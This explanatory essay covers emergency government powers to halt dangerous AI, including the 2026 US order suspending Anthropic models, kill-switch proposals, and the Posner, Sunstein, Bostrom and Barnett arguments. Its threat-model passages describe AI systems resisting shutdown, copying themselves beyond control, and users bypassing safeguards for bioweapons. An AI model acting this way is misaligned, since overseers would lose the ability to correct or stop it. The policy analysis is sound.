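# Emergency government powers to prevent catastrophic harm from AI and other technologies

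## What an emergency pre-emptive power is

An emergency power is authority to respond to an exceptional threat faster, or with fewer procedural checks, than ordinary law allows. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from two artificial intelligence (AI) models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

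The order was pre-emptive, meaning that the government issued it to prevent a feared harm before it occurred. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) called the order unprecedented. Lawmakers and officials have proposed other shutdown powers. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious AI incident. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let state officials halt AI systems they judge dangerous (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

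### Ordinary rules, emergency response and pre-emption

Governments control most dangerous technology through ordinary regulation. An agency publishes standing rules, applies them to every company in an industry, and normally gives a company notice and a hearing before penalising it or revoking its licence. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts, then separately approves its production. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses aviation, medicines and nuclear power as templates for licensing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most AI laws and bills are less demanding than licensing. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared US state bills with foreign rules and found the same duties recurring: a developer must write a plan for handling severe harms, publish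 it (often with parts blacked out) and assess its models' risks.

Emergency response begins when harm is already under way, as when firefighters break down a door because they can see smoke. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the AI counterpart of shutting down a data centre where an AI system is running outside its owners' control, or where an attacker is using an AI system for a large cyberattack.

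Officials issue a pre-emptive order because they predict harm. Such an order is hard to judge even in hindsight. If no harm follows, the order may have prevented it, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

Licensing also aims to prevent harm, but it differs from a pre-emptive order in procedure. Every developer can read a licensing rule before starting work, whereas a pre-emptive order typically names one company or system, takes effect at once and leaves most of the argument for later. California's proposal follows this pattern. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) reports that a shutdown order would bind the developer immediately, and that the developer could then challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction.

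Most proposals also specify a trigger, an event or finding required before officials may use the power. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred, although some of the incidents the bill covers, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, could happen before anyone gets hurt. Under the California proposal, officials would instead need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.

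Real schemes mix these categories. California's Legislative Analyst's Office says a proposed state initiative would create a commission to certify AI companies every year and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, which would combine ordinary regulation with an emergency power. Federal policy is harder to classify. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised President Trump's executive order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that by October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models, which left developers unsure which models it covered. Governments can also persuade companies to act voluntarily. *The Law of Stop* (2026) attributes a delay by OpenAI to voluntary agreements, so the delay involved no emergency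 power in the strict sense, even if the government applied pressure.

### The measures, from mildest to harshest

Each measure applies to some stage of a model's development or use. A developer first trains the model by using thousands of specialised chips in data centres to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer then runs the finished model for customers, which also takes chips. The computing power these chips provide is called "compute".

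The mildest order requires the developer to block or slow a single function of a model, such as searching software for security flaws, while the rest of the model stays in service. People who used that function for good purposes lose it too. In the case of flaw-finding, they include the defenders of computer systems, who, as Anthropic points out, use it every day.

Suspending access takes the whole model away from some or all of its users. The order goes to the developer or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and it affects everyone who has built work around the model. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), an analysis for businesses, warns that many international companies could lose American AI tools that their operations depend on.

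A ban on release applies earlier, before the public has the model. The developer loses the income from the model and the public any benefits it would have brought, which are easy to overlook because nobody had come to rely on them. The developer keeps the model and can still use it internally unless the order forbids that too. The term "deployment ban" covers both orders to withhold a model from release and orders to suspend access to one already released.

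An order to halt training prevents the creation of a new model. It also goes to the developer, which may lose the money it has spent on the training run and fall behind any rivals that continue. Everyone else waits longer for the next model's benefits. The order does not affect finished models. Barnett and colleagues note that if a developer has already trained a dangerous system, authorities need to restrict its operation instead.

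Compute control is broader. It limits or halts the use of AI chips and data centres for training or running models. The order may go to developers, cloud companies or data centre owners. Some caps are narrow. For example, the California plan would let the state limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes this as the most valuable part of the plan. A general cap is far more disruptive, because the same chips also serve medical research, translation and many other harmless uses.

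The strongest of these powers lets officials close a facility. When the operator of a data centre is ordered to close, it cuts the power or the network connection. Every customer with work running there loses service, including those who have nothing to do with the dangerous model. Barnett and colleagues consider going further if an AI system has spread to personal computers. They suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, but are not sure it would work.

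This ranking is approximate. Closing one small data centre for a day may do less damage than a month-long suspension of a model with hundreds of millions of users.

### What people mean by catastrophic harm

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Barnett and colleagues warn of far larger harm, in which AI could disempower humanity or lead to its extinction. An argument that holds for harm of one size may fail for harm of another, so a claim about catastrophe means little unless it specifies the size of the harm.

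One of the three dangers that dominate the discussion is a large-scale cyberattack. A model that can find flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them, and copies of it can work on many targets at once. CalMatters reported that Newsom convened the experts behind California's recommendations after AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had attacked governments, banks and private companies.

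Another fear is that a model will give a person with no scientific training expert-level help in making biological weapons. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop a pathogen.

Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain what an AI system does. Wasil and colleagues sketch one route to it. A company under pressure from competitors uses its best model to speed up its own AI research. The experiments multiply until few staff understand them. Managers come to trust the model because it produces useful results, so they give it more computing power and wider access. By then it can copy itself to other machines and resist attempts to shut it down. Wasil and colleagues intend the sketch as a test of the government's preparations, and they call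 the particular takeover story they attach to it quite unlikely.

AI companies watch for much the same dangers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR found that every company policy it studied set thresholds for dangerous AI abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, assisting cyberattacks and replicating without human help.

Some of these harms would be hard to reverse, so people discuss pre-empting them as well as responding to them. Wasil and colleagues also examine the theft of model weights by a foreign state, and observe that a government has few options once the thief has a copy. They conclude that governments should prepare for plausible threats without waiting for certainty.

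### Proportionality

Courts in many countries ask whether a severe government measure is proportionate. The Venice Commission (2020), which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, lists necessity and proportionality among the principles that govern a state of emergency. The full proportionality test has four steps, which can be illustrated with the example of a town park.

After a storm, a large tree leans over a park's main path, and the council closes the park. A judge reviewing the closure first asks whether the council has a legitimate aim, such as protecting walkers, rather than punishing a neighbourhood for how it voted. The judge then asks whether the closure helps to achieve that aim, which it does not if the tree is going to fall outward into the street. The judge also considers milder measures, such as a fence around the tree, which might protect people just as well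 and leave the rest of the park open. Even if only full closure will work, the judge must still weigh the harm it does against the harm it prevents. If the park contains the only footpath to a hospital, closing it may do too much harm.

An order to an AI developer raises the same questions. California's proposal would address one of them by legally requiring officials to choose the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat. They would also have to lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed.

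### Lawful, wise and legitimate

In debates about emergency orders, people often fail to distinguish between lawfulness, wisdom and legitimacy. An order is lawful if a statute or constitution gives the official authority to issue it and the official stays within that authority. It is wise if, on the information available, it can be expected to prevent more harm than it causes. It is legitimate if it has a rightful claim to be obeyed, which comes from lawful authority, fair procedure and accountability to the people affected.

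The answers can differ. The council may have the legal power to close the park but be foolish to use it, because its own surveyor has reported that the tree is sound. A passer-by with no authority may padlock the gates an hour before the tree comes down, which is unlawful but turns out to save lives. Lawfulness is also only one part of legitimacy. The council may act within its powers against a real danger but give no reasons, hear no objections and ignore an identical tree in the park across town. That closure is weak on legitimacy even if a court would uphold it.

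Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the 2018 export-control statute as the most likely legal basis for the June 2026 order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models, but the government had published neither the basis nor its reasons. Anthropic complied, and agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* reports that many observers also wanted more government involvement in AI but objected to how this order came about. The Venice Commission's *Emergency powers* holds that the rule of law must prevail even in a genuine emergency, so its standards cover who may declare, oversee and prolong one.

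### Four positions

According to the magnitude argument, a large enough possible harm justifies strong measures even when its probability is low. Supporters of standby powers want legislatures to enact emergency powers in advance that officials could use only when a stated condition is met. Others would have the executive act first, using its existing authority, and answer to courts and legislators afterwards. Still others oppose giving governments any emergency powers over AI.

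The magnitude argument is about when a government should act, while standby powers and executive action are ways of acting. Someone can therefore accept the magnitude argument, prefer standby powers, and still want the president to act without them if the danger arrives before the legislation does. Someone can also accept the argument and side with the opponents. Barnett and colleagues count an extreme concentration of power among the dangers of AI, and people who fear that outcome most may see government control of every data centre as part of the threat.

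## The case that a large enough harm justifies acting on a small probability

People insure their homes against fires that most of them will never have, and the magnitude argument applies the same reasoning to governments. Its best-known advocate is Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor who wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) starts from the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If a wave of that size comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, it kills an average of 2,500 a year. Sirens, broadcasts and some public education would prevent many of those deaths at a cost well below any reasonable value of the lives saved. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than the losses it prevented, so the argument does not justify it there.

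The same argument for an emergency order needs four premises. First, an enormous disaster has a small but nonzero probability. Second, the loss multiplied by that probability is still large. Third, the order would remove a meaningful part of the risk. Fourth, the order would do less harm than it can be expected to prevent, counting everything people value. If all four hold, a government that waits for proof is taking a bad gamble, even if the disaster never happens.

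Posner (2008) argues in *Public policy towards catastrophe* that policymakers routinely pay too little attention to disasters of low or unknown probability. Before the 2005 flood in New Orleans, the US Army Corps of Engineers put the chance of such a flood at 0.33% a year, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years.

Posner also applied the argument to pre-emptive force. Healy (2004), in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*, quotes his example of a country that sees a 50% chance that an adversary will attack once its military build-up is complete, at a cost to the victim of 100. The expected cost is 50, and Posner would have the country weigh such costs and benefits whether or not the attack is imminent. Posner (2004), in *Preventive War Commentary*, admitted that the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq showed how hard such probabilities are to estimate. But anyone who strikes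 first acts on a probability below one, because the adversary might have changed its mind, so a government that insists on certainty can never act preventively.

According to a hostile review quoted in the blog post *The economics of catastrophe* (2004), Posner wanted a "science court" of experts to examine dangerous government projects and a federal board with authority to forbid research.

### Calculating the threshold

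Posner based his calculation on a rule from accident law. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's *Catastrophe*, explains that Posner used this rule in reverse. He divided the government's annual spending on a risk by the loss the disaster would cause to get the probability implied by the spending. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year against bioterrorism. Posner valued the loss from an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, so the implied probability was two in a million per year. He thought the real probability was much higher and concluded that the country was spending too little.

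Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objected that Posner had counted only direct spending on biodefence, when intelligence work, military action against terrorists and ordinary medical research also protect against a plague. The magazine guessed that including these would put the implied probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and Posner had offered no estimate of his own to compare with this. More basically, Parson found that Posner's ratio leaves out how much safety the money buys. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the risk is.

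A rule for emergency orders therefore needs a term for effectiveness. Let p be the probability of the harm, e the share of the risk that the order removes, H the size of the harm and C the cost of the order. The order prevents an expected loss of p × e × H, so the government should act if

p × e × H > C

Dividing both sides by e × H gives the lowest probability at which the order is worth its cost:

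p* = C / (e × H)

Suppose an order to suspend a model would cost its developer and users $2 billion and remove only a fifth of the risk, perhaps because rival models could do much of the same damage. If the feared harm is $1 trillion, the threshold probability is $2 billion divided by $200 billion, or 1%. If the harm is $100 trillion, the threshold is 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

C should also include the harm the power itself may do. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that officials use the new power for lasting abuse, such as permanent political control over what AI systems may tell people, and that this would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion, which raises C from $2 billion to $12 billion and multiplies both thresholds by six. A remote chance of abuse can therefore add more to C than the immediate disruption does. The last column of the table shows the case where the order is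 also nearly useless.

| Size of the harm (all figures invented) | C = $2 billion, e = 0.2 | C = $12 billion, e = 0.2 | C = $12 billion, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | 6% | never worth it (120%) |
| $100 trillion | 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.2% |

The probability and the cost have to cover the same period, which is why Posner matches annual costs with annual losses. A one-month suspension doesn't reduce the risk in the other eleven months unless the developer uses the month to fix the problem.

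An order can also pass the test when a less expensive one would be better. Suppose the probability is 10% and the harm $1 trillion, and leave abuse aside. Suspending one model would cost $2 billion and prevent an expected loss of $20 billion. Closing several data centres would cost $20 billion and remove a quarter of the risk, preventing an expected loss of $25 billion, so it passes too. But the government would be paying an extra $18 billion to prevent an extra $5 billion in expected losses. Parson makes the general point that Hand's rule leads to the right level of precaution when applied to each additional step.

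The inputs are much less certain than the algebra. Before the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new particle collider in 2000, some people feared it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Posner estimated that the collider was worth $400 million more than it cost. He then put the annual risk of annihilation at one in 10 million, which turned the gain into a loss of $100 million. Parson points out that physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, had put the upper bound at one in 500 million. With their figure, the risk costs only about $10 million, and the collider is still worth running.

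Parson also noticed that Posner drops the formula when he reaches bioterrorism. The main remedies there are police powers and limits on research, and their burdens are hard to express in dollars. The formula is hard to apply to emergency powers for the same reason, since much of the harm they do is also hard to price. The summary of Posner's chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* suggests that the legal profession may be making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much vigorous measures harm civil liberties. Parson had some sympathy with this, but answered that advocates of security had done just as little to show that they could be trusted with liberty.

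### When nobody knows the probability

The formula needs a probability, and there may be no sound way to get one for a new technology. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposed special precautions against worst cases, partly because people fail to grasp the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. His other reason was the difference between risk, where one can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty, where one can list the outcomes but not say how likely they are. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer.

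Officials can sometimes decide without an exact estimate. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for this. For example, a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having even if the true benefit is at the low end. Likewise, if the threshold p* is 1% and every serious estimate falls between 2% and 30%, officials can act without settling the dispute, but they can't if the estimates run from 0.001% to 10%, because some of those fall below the threshold.

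When even a range of probabilities is unavailable, some theorists recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A, you either get $100 or get shot, and under option B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B seems sensible. Gardiner, following John Rawls, limits the rule to situations where there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the rejected option could end in something unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be credible.

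The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI because, as Sunstein says, eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that consistently followed the maximin rule could ruin itself, because after using its resources to remove one uncertain catastrophe it might have nothing left for hazards that were 90% likely and merely very bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, therefore calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but allows exceptions, including true uncertainty and probability distributions with "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are more likely than usual.

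By 2024 Sunstein had reduced the choice to a rough comparison that doesn't require probabilities. Officials should compare how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes with how much they would lose by guarding against it. If a genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and accepts that governments will then sometimes take too many precautions. For AI, this reasoning supports delaying one model by a month much more readily than halting all training indefinitely, which would sacrifice far more.

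### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from the size of the harm much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mix of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

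Nuclear weapons turned out to be what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a harmful technology that does not by default destroy civilization, because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The government could try to ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain the ban without spreading the secret, and students would work it out anyway. Even if the government tried to confiscate all the glass, somebody would sooner or later destroy a city, and somebody else would then destroy another.

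Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and the world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

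If a technology lets any of those few people kill millions, deterrence fails, because some of them do not care about punishment. Bostrom argues that states would then need to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared. In his "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the feed and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send a drone or the police. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. Bostrom also considers that, without such a system, frightened governments might jail anyone who appears to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few cities had been lost.

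Domestic policing would not be enough if some states refused to do it, or if the dangerous actors were states themselves. Bostrom therefore argues that some technologies would also require a global authority that can compel governments. In his view, a country that declined to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

These conclusions depend on the hypothesis, which Bostrom regards as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no verdict on whether the world should build such powers. The strength of the reason for building them is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Bostrom weighs that reason against the danger that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone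 to try an alternative. Both dangers belong in C, and they are vastly larger than the harm of suspending a model.

Bostrom's point about timing also applies to less extensive powers. The warning before a catastrophe might last only days, but a system of control takes years to build. A state that wants to use such a system in an emergency therefore has to build it beforehand and keep it on standby.

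### Stakes without a limit

The threshold p* = C/(eH) falls as H rises, and it approaches zero if H can grow without limit. Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. He doubled the 6 billion deaths to allow for people who would never be born and valued each life at $50,000. An order that costs $12 billion and removes a fifth of the risk then has a threshold of 0.01%. But humanity might last for a very long time, and Posner's doubling allows for only one more population of the same size. If the loss were a million times larger, the threshold would be one in ten billion. Nobody can show that the chance of a new model ending humanity is smaller than that, so any suspicion would justify any order against any developer.

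Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs anything a believer gives up on earth. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You do not believe him, so he offers a thousand years of happy life, then a million, then a billion. As long as his promises grow faster than your doubts, the expected value of handing over the wallet eventually exceeds the value of keeping it. Philosophers call accepting this result fanaticism, the view that however good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one is worth more.

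Posner's critics quickly saw the political version of this argument. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, reproduces a parody in which a blogger called the Medium Lobster calculates the expected cost of an attack by moon men at 1,500. Destroying the moon would cost only 1,000, including the damage from falling wreckage, so the blogger concludes that destroying it is the only rational course. Healy's serious objection was that Posner used prices for extremely unlikely disasters after admitting that such prices are essentially arbitrary. Weitzman (2009) also found that catastrophes with tiny and very poorly known probabilities are very hard to analyze economically.

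One reply is to put a ceiling on H. If no loss counts for more than $600 trillion, the threshold for the $12 billion order never falls below 0.01%, and the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer above the ceiling. But somebody has to choose the ceiling, and the threshold depends on that choice. Parson calculates that a more conventional value of life would make Posner's figure 40 to 100 times larger. A figure 100 times larger would lower the threshold to one in a million. A ceiling also implies that once a disaster is bad enough, further deaths make no difference to what a government should do, and few people believe that.

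Another reply demands a minimum of evidence before a possibility enters the calculation at all, as Gardiner does in requiring that threats be credible. This minimum works better as a test of the evidence behind a probability than of its size. A government that ignored every probability below, say, one in a million would ignore each of a thousand separate hazards with a probability of one in two million, although together they amount to about one in 2,000. It would also ignore large asteroids. Parson gives the annual chance of an impact that kills most or all people as roughly one in 50 to 100 million, and people take that figure seriously because it rests on craters and tracked orbits. The moon men fail a test of evidence, but an official can meet it by describing how a model would cause the harm and showing that it has the necessary abilities.

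Government action can also risk catastrophe. Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, protested that Posner ignored the state's part in creating the dangers he wanted it to control, and that more state power brings more potential for abuse. To put this into the formula, suppose the order has a probability q of leading to a permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe itself. When both harms are immense, ordinary costs hardly matter and the sizes of the harms cancel out, so the government should act only if p × e is greater than q. If e is 0.2 and q is 0.1%, p must exceed 0.5%, however large H becomes. The decision again depends on comparing probabilities, as it should. This objection is strong against Bostrom's global surveillance and fairly strong against permanent government control of all AI chips. It has little force against a thirty-day suspension of one model, because the risk of that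 leading to permanent tyranny is itself rather Pascalian.

In *Consequentialism for beginners*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2004), asks whether one should judge general rules by their probable consequences, rather than each act, as Posner does. A government that issues a $12 billion order on a one-in-ten-billion suspicion has in effect adopted a rule, and the same suspicion applies to every other powerful model. A thousand such orders would cost $12 trillion. Critics answered that inaction has unknown consequences too. In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, John Q (2004) called this symmetry between action and inaction "only apparent" and stressed that people overestimate their own capabilities. Quiggin was writing about wars, where this tendency has a long record, but it seems a weaker reason against an order that officials can cancel the next morning.

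### Acting while it is still possible

If a government could always act later, it would have little reason to act on weak evidence now. Sunstein's 2006 paper therefore treats irreversibility as a separate ground for precaution. When regulators face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood, Sunstein advises them to buy an "option" to prevent it later. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a register of AI chips costs $1 billion and makes it possible to halt training later. If there is a 5% chance that the government will need the halt, and the halt would then be worth $100 billion, the register is worth $5 billion today. The government can set up the register without deciding now whether AI is dangerous enough to stop.

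In 2004, Posner set superintelligent machines aside as decades away, and in his chapter summary he took modest comfort in the time left to prepare. In *The Closing Window*, published in August, Barnett (2026) argues that governments are now losing their chance to halt dangerous AI activities. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and was lead author of the earlier study of how to carry out such a halt. The new paper examines what could make a halt infeasible even if major governments agreed that they needed one.

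Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, in large data centres that governments can find, inspect and switch off. Running the finished model takes a single cluster of only a few chips, so a government that wants to contain a trained model must monitor far smaller installations, and far more of them.

Deleting the model does not solve the problem. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save it at intervals. Even a developer that had erased every copy could not prove it to a rival state. If the developer has released the weights, or someone has stolen them, people can run the model in secret. If the model can copy itself to new machines and resist shutdown, even cutting off the global internet might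 not stop it.

Barnett lists fifteen developments that would weaken governments' control and rates how reversible each is. Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. The remaining five are almost impossible to undo: continued progress in training methods, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that operates autonomously.

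As training methods improve, governments could quickly lose the ability to detect dangerous AI training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 100 chips would be enough in a little over six years at the slow rate, or in less than two at the fast rate. Those 100 chips would fit in a small room, making them much harder for an inspector to find than a building with 100,000.

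This supports preparation much better than it supports an immediate halt. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in few places, develop ways to monitor data centres, require developers to report dangerous abilities, and start talks between the United States and China. The paper presents these measures as relatively cheap, so they have a small C in the formula, and they raise the e of any later order. The measures may also provoke evasion. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. This resembles Healy's objection to Posner that adversaries adjust their plans in response to one's own.

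One weakness in the case for acting early, which Barnett partly concedes, is that there are no visible "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do, and governments may learn only afterwards that they have crossed a line. Barnett concludes that they should act early. A sceptic can reply that if nobody can see the line, anyone can claim at any time that this is the last chance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) warned in September that the window might close "within just a few years", and Barnett's warning came eleven months later. Both may be right, but a warning that could be given in any year does little to help an official decide when to act.

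Emergency powers can also have effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. If an emergency order delays a medical discovery, the deaths of patients in the meantime cannot be undone. Bostrom quotes a warning that a surveillance system would be difficult to dismantle once established.

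The claim that a government has one last chance to act is more persuasive when it concerns a particular step, such as a developer's plan to publish a model's weights on Friday. Officials can check such a plan fairly easily, and no order can recall the weights once they are published. A general claim that time to act is running out is harder to check, though officials can partly test it by counting the chips outside large data centres and measuring how much computing power a given ability requires.

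## The case for shutdown powers written into law in advance

A chip register helps a government find the machines that AI systems run on. Supporters of standby powers also want the law written in advance, so that an official who has to stop a system at short notice already knows who may order what, against whom and for how long.

The best argument for writing shutdown powers into law in advance is that a prepared government can be precise. Officials who have to improvise use whatever statute is available, and the company they target has made no arrangements to comply. The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export controls, which depend on nationality, and ended up cutting off Americans too. A law passed beforehand could have required the company to build the means to suspend particular users or functions, and required officials to try those narrower measures first.

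Under the magnitude argument, a more precise order has a lower threshold because it costs less. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion harm, suspending a whole model cost $2 billion and had a threshold of 1%. If the company can reduce the risk by the same amount by disabling only the dangerous function, at a cost of $100 million, the threshold falls to 0.05%. Officials can then act on weaker evidence, and they do less damage when they are wrong. Critics of standby powers aren't reassured by this, because officials would probably also act more often.

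Writing the law early also makes it easier to agree on fair procedure. Before a crisis, legislators cannot tell whether the first order will apply to a company the government likes or one it is quarrelling with, so both parties have some reason to insist on evidence, a hearing and a time limit. Once a particular company is the likely target, at least one party may no longer have a reason to insist on these protections.

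### Short terms and rising majorities

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman worked out the best-known design of this kind in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He expected more attacks and feared that after each one, frightened politicians would pass another repressive law and leave it in force. He wanted a framework enacted in advance that would let a government briefly take harsh measures, such as detaining suspects on less evidence than usual, and then require it to stop.

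Under his design, the executive can declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two, while the legislature assembles. A simple majority can then extend it for two months. The next two-month extension requires 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one, starting a little over six months in, 80%. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires 60% of the National Assembly for any extension after the first.

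In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate that meets in January. If Ackerman's thresholds applied there, the Democrats could approve a first term of emergency powers by themselves, but they would need four Republicans for the first renewal and 24 for the third.

Ackerman also wanted the opposition to control the committees that oversee the emergency, and wanted the government to compensate innocent people it had detained. Compensation would also suit AI shutdowns. If the government had to pay a developer whose model turned out to be harmless, officials would feel some of the cost of a mistaken order.

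The requirement for rising majorities suits AI less well. A wave of terrorist attacks may end, but a model that can help design a pathogen in March can still do so in September, when a fifth of the legislature could put it back on sale by blocking renewal of the shutdown. Ackerman's design works for AI only if the legislature uses the six months to pass an ordinary law about that kind of model, with hearings and a public record. That is a reasonable demand, though a deadlocked legislature might fail to meet it. Such time limits have a mixed record elsewhere.

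### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argue for early preparation for AI specifically. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody can say what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that governments will eventually oversee a technology with such large military uses, and that competent institutions take years to build.

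They conclude that governments should hold off on heavy regulation and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later, even if there is a 95% chance that the money will be wasted. This is another version of the magnitude argument, and it is hard to attack because what it risks is mostly public money. Parson's objection to Posner still applies, since spending that doesn't improve a government's response is worth nothing however large the danger.

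Most of the spending would go on information and people. Winter and Bullock want developers to report to the government on their most advanced models, and point out that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want outside audits, legal protection for employees who report dangers, more government testing of models, better security for model weights, and a reserve corps of private experts for the government to call on in an emergency. They argue that a better-informed government can respond less heavy-handedly.

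Winter and Bullock reject moratoria, such as a treaty against frontier AI development or a ban on building data centres. They argue that if democracies stopped, research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, so the overall danger might not fall. They accept that in theory a small chance of an unlimited loss can outweigh a large finite benefit, but AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, in which case the benefits of continuing are as hard to cap as the risks. They also doubt that governments can predict technology well enough to choose the right restrictions in advance. For example, the United States regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of that law obsolete almost at once.

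These are good reasons against an indefinite halt, but they are weaker against a short order aimed at a single model, because such an order gives foreign rivals little time to catch up and delays few benefits. Winter and Bullock added that moratoria had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That prediction now looks weaker than the rest of their essay. In November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), voters passed dozens of ballot measures restricting data centres, though local limits on construction are far narrower than a national ban on training.

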